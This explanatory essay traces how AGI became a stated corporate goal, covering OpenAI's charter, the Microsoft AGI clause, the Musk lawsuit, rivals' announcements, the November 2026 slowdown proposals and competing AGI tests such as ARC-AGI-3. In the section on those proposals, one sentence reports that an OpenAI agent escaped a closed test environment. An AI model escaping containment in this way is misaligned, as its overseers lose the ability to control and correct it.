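OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. The charter made AGI the company's official goal and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) concluded that OpenAI was "all-in on AGI". Altman had proposed much the same goal to Musk three years earlier, so the charter made an existing goal public.

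The draft that Altman sent to Musk a week before publication used the phrase "economically-valuable creative work". The published definition omits "creative", so it also covers routine and physical work, which is a much broader requirement. Both versions compare AI with paid workers, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula.

The definition is easier to understand than their formula but no easier to apply, because the charter does not specify how to count work or who decides. Suppose office jobs accounted for 60% of all wages but only 40% of all hours worked. A system that outperformed people at every office job and nothing else would be AGI if work were counted by wages, but not by hours.

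OpenAI's charter promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise fits the founders' fear of a race, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values. The charter also warned that the company would need "substantial resources".

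OpenAI has since described AGI in other ways. In July 2019 it described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* now describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI published in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the charter, which mentions it 12 times.

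### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first billion

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if the company became extraordinarily valuable, and OpenAI's *OpenAI LP* (2019) predicted that success would create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe to investors and staff. Later investors negotiated their own caps. By 2021 Altman put the figure in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post.

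On the same day, Brockman and Sutskever explained the thinking behind the company in *The OpenAI Mission*. They wrote that AI had stalled repeatedly over 60 years, but that since 2012 deep learning had made steady progress in many fields with a small, simple set of tools. This made it reasonable, they argued, to start taking AGI seriously, though it was hard to know how far away it was. Of the founders' public statements, this one most directly connects deep learning's progress with the goal of AGI.

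Altman had sent Musk a draft of the company's announcement five days earlier. In the draft, OpenAI admitted that it had not been able to raise billions as a nonprofit. In the published version, it explained instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. In both, OpenAI hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI, but the draft made an exception for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing". OpenAI removed that exception from the published version, although Altman had told Musk in the covering email that he was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment.

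Four months later, OpenAI announced in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI* (2019) that Microsoft would invest $1 billion, several times what all donors had given, and become its exclusive cloud provider. Brockman wrote that building a product would have been the obvious way to pay for computing but would have changed the company's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. That October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019).

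OpenAI needed so much money because it was trying to build AGI, but under this arrangement Microsoft's investment did not buy rights to AGI itself.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence would end with AGI, and at first OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. This protected the mission, since no investor could own the most important technology. But the board also had a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had an equally obvious reason to want it declared late. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle such a dispute.

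Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces the clause's wording through OpenAI's announcements and press reports. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

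The reported $100 billion test makes little sense as a definition of intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow program with a huge market, while a machine as capable as any scientist might earn nothing if a competitor gave away a similar one. The test is still quite sensible as a contract term, because it ends Microsoft's rights at the point where the early investors could collect everything the profit caps allowed, and because disputes about profits are easier to settle than disputes about intelligence. But the agreement is not public, and the reported test depends on what systems are able to earn, which leaves room for dispute.

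The companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation and Microsoft held about 27% of it. OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) sets out the new terms:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.
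- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

The extension of Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI changed more than the panel did, though the panel drew most of the attention. The original licence excluded AGI. Under the new terms, once AGI was reached, Microsoft would keep its rights to the models and lose only its rights to the research methods and its share of revenue.

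In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both interpret this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI's announcement of the "AGI era" five months later therefore did not change what it owed Microsoft.

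### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a commercial business and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it. Altman testified that the founders had believed that no one person should control AGI, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). This testimony helped his defense, but Brockman and Sutskever had made the same argument to Musk in 2017.

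On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had three years to sue, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim.

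The emails support both sides on this point. Musk received the draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, about five years before he sued, and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. But he messaged Altman to complain of "a bait and switch" in October 2022, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion.

Musk called the outcome a technicality and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors never decided whether the founders' emails and promises had created a charitable trust.

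## How other companies took up the goal

Several of OpenAI's rivals were founded by people who had left it. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By then, much larger companies had also begun to announce artificial general intelligence as a goal.

Announcements are easy to make and show only what a company wants people to think it is pursuing. Spending and hiring are harder to fake, but they are ambiguous, because the same chips can be used to train a chatbot, rank advertisements or try to build AGI.

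### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

In May 2021 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's founders had split from OpenAI over its direction after Microsoft's first investment. The report, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, relied on two unnamed people familiar with the split. About 12 other former OpenAI researchers had reportedly joined Anthropic by June, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

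In its launch statement, Anthropic (2021) gave its goal as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and did not use the term AGI. It had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million to study the safety of models that need a lot of computing power.

Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its founders had worked on scaling laws and GPT-3, and they expected more computing power to keep improving AI. By simple extrapolation, they thought AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. They argued that some dangers would appear only in systems close to human level, so safety researchers had to work with the largest models. On this argument, a company builds near-human AI to learn how to make it safe, but it also becomes one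 more competitor for the other companies building it. The founders called this a difficult trade-off.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that he disliked the term AGI because it was imprecise and burdened with hype, and that he preferred "powerful AI". He also criticized company leaders who talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. But his own goal was at least as ambitious as theirs. By powerful AI he meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI's charter requires only that AI outperform people at most economically valuable work. Amodei's definition requires much more ability in intellectual work but less in physical work, since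 his system needs no body. He was still using the term "powerful AI" in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

### What the others announced

| Company | Date | Stated goal | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2023 | More capable AI and ultimately AGI | Merged two laboratories and released Gemini that December |
| xAI | July 2023 | To "understand the true nature of the universe" by building AGI | Installed 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 2024 |
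| DeepSeek | 2023 | AGI | Released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 |
| Meta | January 2024 | "Full general intelligence" | Planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's best GPUs by the end of the year |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Safe superintelligence, as its only product | Raised $1 billion within three months |
| Alibaba | February 2025 | AGI, and from September superintelligence | Budgeted 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for three years of cloud and AI infrastructure |
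| Meta | June and July 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" | Paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | "Humanist superintelligence" | Formed a team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind |

Musk's actions differed most from his words. He registered xAI on 9 March 2023. Less than two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter he had signed, which asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By July 2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 24 times the compute used for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Musk may have sincerely wanted a pause and also wanted his own company in case nobody paused. OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly about Google in 2015.

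Meta and DeepSeek had bought many of their chips before announcing the goal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company ordered large numbers of GPUs in 2022 to improve its recommendations of short videos, and ordered extra in case it needed them for something else. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares and had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2021. Owning the chips may have made the goal attractive to both companies, so the purchases are poor evidence that they already had that goal.

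### Did ChatGPT make the goal credible?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Every announcement in the table came later, as one would expect if these systems had persuaded executives that AGI was possible. Anthropic is the clear exception. Its founders had helped build GPT-3 and raised $704 million before ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed, and in March 2023 it gave this as its reason. The explanation fits a fear of speeding up a race, but a company that had simply fallen behind a competitor would also have released its model then.

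In December 2022, the New York Times reported that managers at Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. The following April, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. Brain had begun in 2011, according to Google DeepMind, as a project to explore how modern AI could transform Google's products, while DeepMind had set out to build general AI. ChatGPT probably led Google to put Brain, which had invented the transformer, under Hassabis, who had pursued AGI since 2010. After the merger, Hassabis's researchers also had to help build Google's products.

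The other cases are harder to judge, because any announcement made in 2024 or 2025 had to come after ChatGPT, and the order of events is therefore little evidence of what caused it. Zuckerberg announced the goal almost 14 months after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft took three years, although it had used GPT-4 before the public did. Apple had seen the same chatbots as everyone else, but it released AI features in 2024 without announcing any such goal. Believing that AGI was possible was therefore not enough to make a company pursue it.

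ChatGPT also showed that the technology worked and that many people wanted it. An executive would have started buying chips in 2023 whether they had come to believe in AGI or only wanted a chatbot business.

### Rivalry and recruitment

The movement of people explains some cases better than ChatGPT does. Amodei, Musk, Sutskever and Suleyman had all helped to found or lead OpenAI or DeepMind before they led a competitor. They already knew the idea of AGI before ChatGPT, and each kept the goal when he left, usually after a dispute over who should control the work.

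The need to recruit researchers explains Meta's first announcement well. Zuckerberg told The Verge in January 2024 that Meta needed general intelligence for the products it wanted to build, and that it was important to say so because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. O'Brien (2024), in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*, notes that Meta had long employed researchers on reasoning and planning, so Zuckerberg's attention to AGI was mainly a change of tone. At Amazon, the head scientist for Alexa became head scientist for AGI. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told O'Brien that many researchers would choose an institute whose goal was AGI over an "old-school AI institute", provided it had the resources. In 2009, by contrast, Legg's acquaintances had kept AGI out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks.

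In 2025 Meta paid a great deal to hire the people it wanted, since its bolder goal did not guarantee that they would come. Altman, whose staff Meta was trying to hire, said it was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, who had founded Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever a year earlier. That October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the new team of star recruits. The hiring is better evidence that Meta wanted to catch up with its competitors than that it wanted superintelligence, because the same researchers could also improve its chatbot.

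Amodei has described how hiring can spread an idea from one company to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His account is favorable to Anthropic and concerns safety practices rather than AGI, but a company that loses researchers to laboratories with a more ambitious goal has the same reason to copy that goal.

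Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's main goal on 20 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. The timing suggests rivalry, but DeepSeek's success may have affected Wu's statements more than Alibaba's plans. Alibaba had published its own language models since 2023, and it would have needed more than a month to plan $53 billion of spending.

Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days after its new contract with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI by itself. The contract is enough to explain the date, although a technical breakthrough and a competitor's announcement may both explain why Microsoft wanted that freedom.

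### Did the goal help to raise money?

Safe Superintelligence is the strongest case for the explanation that companies took up the goal to attract money. It told investors that it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence, so they could only be investing in the goal and in Sutskever's reputation. They invested $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The goal therefore attracted money, but this doesn't show that Sutskever chose it for that reason. He had been writing to Musk about AGI since 2017, and selling a product would have been an easier way to earn money.

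DeepSeek fits this explanation least well. High-Flyer funded it, it had no outside investors in its early years, and it released its main models for free. Yet Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes DeepSeek's main aim as building the first true AGI. Stating that aim could still have helped the company recruit.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba could pay for AI out of the profits of their other businesses, but their managers had to justify the cost to shareholders. Talking about AGI did not reliably help them do this. In April 2024, three months after his announcement, Zuckerberg raised Meta's spending plans, and the company's shares fell by more than 10%. Alibaba's shares rose sharply after Wu's statement in February 2025, but the company also reported good results that day.

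Anthropic and OpenAI need so much outside money that it is hard to tell whether they mainly want AGI or the investment. Sincerely pursuing AGI requires raising such sums, and promising AGI is also a way to attract them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Warnings in a prospectus protect a company from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at the same time.

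### From AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI's leaders were using the word "superintelligence" long before it became common. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a May 2023 statement in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed how to govern systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it. Within the next ten months, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft adopted the word "superintelligence" too.

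One likely reason is that the goal of building AGI no longer set a company apart once most of its competitors claimed to share it. Models had also improved so much that "AGI" had started to sound like a description of the companies' next product.

"Superintelligence" does not always mean a more ambitious goal than AGI. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is an assistant that knows its user well and helps with that person's own aims. He contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work centrally. Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" consists of systems that solve particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, under human control. A program that diagnoses better than every doctor but can do nothing else is superhuman at that task but less general than AGI. Sutskever uses the word in a sense much closer to the usual one, AI that far surpasses people in most fields.

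The older terms are also still in use. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) gives the company's mission as ensuring that "AGI benefits all of humanity".

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement in which they promised outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that on the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Because the new term also covers simple programs, such as one that sorts an agency's mail, its use by the federal government does not indicate how capable a system is meant to be.

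### The statements of 30 November 2026

Two months after the accord and within hours of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for slowing down. Landymore (2026) points out in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that this was four years to the day after the release of ChatGPT.

Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather "never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it imperative to keep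 building smarter AI.

They proposed to measure progress by perplexity, which is usually e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely next tokens. The corrected scaling formula predicts a perplexity of 7.4 for Gopher and 7.2 for Chinchilla, although Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Even a perfect model would score about 6.2 on the same text, so an agreed limit would have to be very precise.

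No perplexity score marks human intelligence either, because even small language models predict the next token better than people do. Kaplan has pointed out that perplexity also doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they did not say where it should be or who would check compliance. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." Limits that can rise would still restrain companies if somebody else decided when to raise them, but the proposal does not say who would decide.

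Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was to give the company time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and to protect its parameters from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

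Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of growth, compute for the largest training runs rises by about 20% in six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments in the meantime, and its competitors are not waiting. The only public evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November is its own statement.

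Other actions would be better evidence of a change in priorities. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents escaped from a closed test environment. But OpenAI was responding to an actual failure, and in the same month it launched products meant to make AI more independent.

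Neither company has given up the goal. Amodei had already asked for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, but he still considers stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build such AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed such AI could be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

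Still, OpenAI's charter treated AGI as a goal, and the company's leaders now treat superintelligence as something to have in limited amounts. Both companies have named a condition under which they would not build it, but each would decide for itself whether that condition had been met. Both also want rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI says cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, but such rules could also protect the companies already in the lead.

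In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) rejects Amodei's view that pausing is infeasible. Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could not slow down for years without losing their lead. The group therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

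## Definitions and tests of AGI, and the claim that it has arrived

Companies that name AGI as their goal need a way to tell when they have reached it. They cannot use Legg and Hutter's formula because nobody can compute it, but four other definitions are at least partly testable. To apply them, a researcher would compare AI with paid workers, rank it against skilled adults, give it the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, or measure how efficiently it learns something new.

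### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Testing this would take a representative sample of paid work, results from people who do that work for a living, and a rule for weighting different jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from September 2025, came fairly close to such a test for office work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their jobs, and other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

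OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary computer programs. Astra took about 40 minutes per task. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July.

Neither score shows whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because OpenAI's tables compare it with other models rather than with workers. A score of 41.4% would be outstanding if a typical office worker scored 30%, but poor if that worker scored 90%. The definition also covers nursing, cooking and building, which these benchmarks don't test.

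Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a deeper objection when she told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If work is weighted by pay, a system that cannot do carers' work could stop counting as AGI because carers got a large pay rise, even though the system had not changed.

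### DeepMind's levels

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 instead of a single threshold. They rate a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, separately from its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) both describe the levels:

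| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About that of an unskilled adult, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | Leading chatbots of 2023 and 2024 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants | None by 2024 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers | None by 2024 |
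| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None by 2024 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None by 2024 |

Morris's group judged systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required, and the tasks used to judge it should matter in the real world, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

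The scale is convenient for discussion but hard to apply, because a general system reaches a level by performing well enough on "most" tasks, and there is no agreed list of tasks. The cut-off also has odd effects. A system at the 99th percentile on 45% of tasks and the 40th on the rest would not reach the Competent level, while one at the 51st percentile on 55% of tasks would, even if it were hopeless at everything else.

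Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale classes systems as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. It proposes a list of the mental abilities that an AGI would have to match.

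### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already set out such a list. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning.

The list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. The questions range from what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete to the plot of a film the system has watched.

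| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

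The total score can mislead because strengths in some areas offset weaknesses in others. A system with zero for storing memories and full marks for everything else would score 90%, yet forget each day's work by the next day. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether such a system could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks's group would also say no, since its definition requires 100%, so the objection applies to the total as a measure of progress and not to the definition.

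*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for breadth. Psychologists set the list of abilities beforehand, so a developer cannot pass by picking the subjects a model is good at. But the definition does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

### Learning something new

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made that requirement central in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts his argument that a high benchmark score shows skill, which a developer can achieve with enough training data. If one player reaches a certain standard after 50 games and another after 50,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learns far more efficiently. Chollet considered that efficiency to be intelligence.

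Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. A few examples show a grid before and after a change, such as a shape being mirrored, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since produced two harder versions. The foundation defines AGI as a system that could learn everything people can learn, with no more experience or resources than they need.

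ARC-AGI-3 uses simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

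A few months later Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than how long the model thought. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness.

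OpenAI had argued for such settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses built for the test. That rule seems reasonable, though it complicates comparisons. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did so. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

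With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected even winning models to need many more actions than people.

By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Its results also show that scores on one version of the test predict little about scores on the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Nor does a system have to be general to score well. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results on the earlier puzzles from networks with just 7 million parameters.

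### Four verdicts on one model

| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, without workers' scores | Not shown |
| DeepMind's levels | 96.0% on graduate-level science questions and 97.6% on research-level mathematics | Yes at the Emerging level, and arguably higher |
| Ten human abilities | Strong in mathematics and reasoning, doubtful in long-term memory | No, unless its notes count as memory and it has no other gaps |
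| Learning new tasks | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Passes the test with the adapter, but the test does not cover every skill |

The DeepMind scale is the most generous because it counts Emerging as a level of AGI. By that standard, the chatbots of 2023 also qualified. Whether Astra also reaches Competent or Expert depends on the tasks chosen. It would do very well on examination questions and less well on long office jobs.

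The ten-abilities test and ARC-AGI-3 raise the same difficulty about memory. Astra's parameters do not change while it works, but in OpenAI's coding program it can keep notes and search its earlier work. Reynolds describes the use of external retrieval and very long inputs as faking persistence. People also keep notebooks, but a psychologist testing their memory takes the notebook away. An employer would not care where the information was stored, so the notes could reasonably count as memory under the economic definition but not under the psychological one.

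The foundation does not call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also believes that an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

### The claims of arrival

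Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the first prominent claim in March 2023, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems from mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code. They concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI. They chose many of the problems themselves and set no threshold in advance, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version. Microsoft stood to gain from excitement about GPT-4, but its licence from OpenAI excluded AGI, so it also had a reason not to want the claim taken literally.

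That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig went further in an essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They pointed out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks predicting text is a special task because it requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He also thinks a model that masters language can take on an open-ended range of requests.

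His argument fits DeepMind's scale well, but it sets a low bar. Few people would have founded a company to build a system that attempts everything and does most of it badly, yet such a system would be general in his sense.

OpenAI made its claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) says that Brockman told reporters he left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified, and added, "I think we're there." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes remarks from The New Stack in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

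OpenAI was more careful than its president. Its launch announcement does not call Astra AGI, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, notes that the company was not officially making that claim. According to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, OpenAI's position is that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI.

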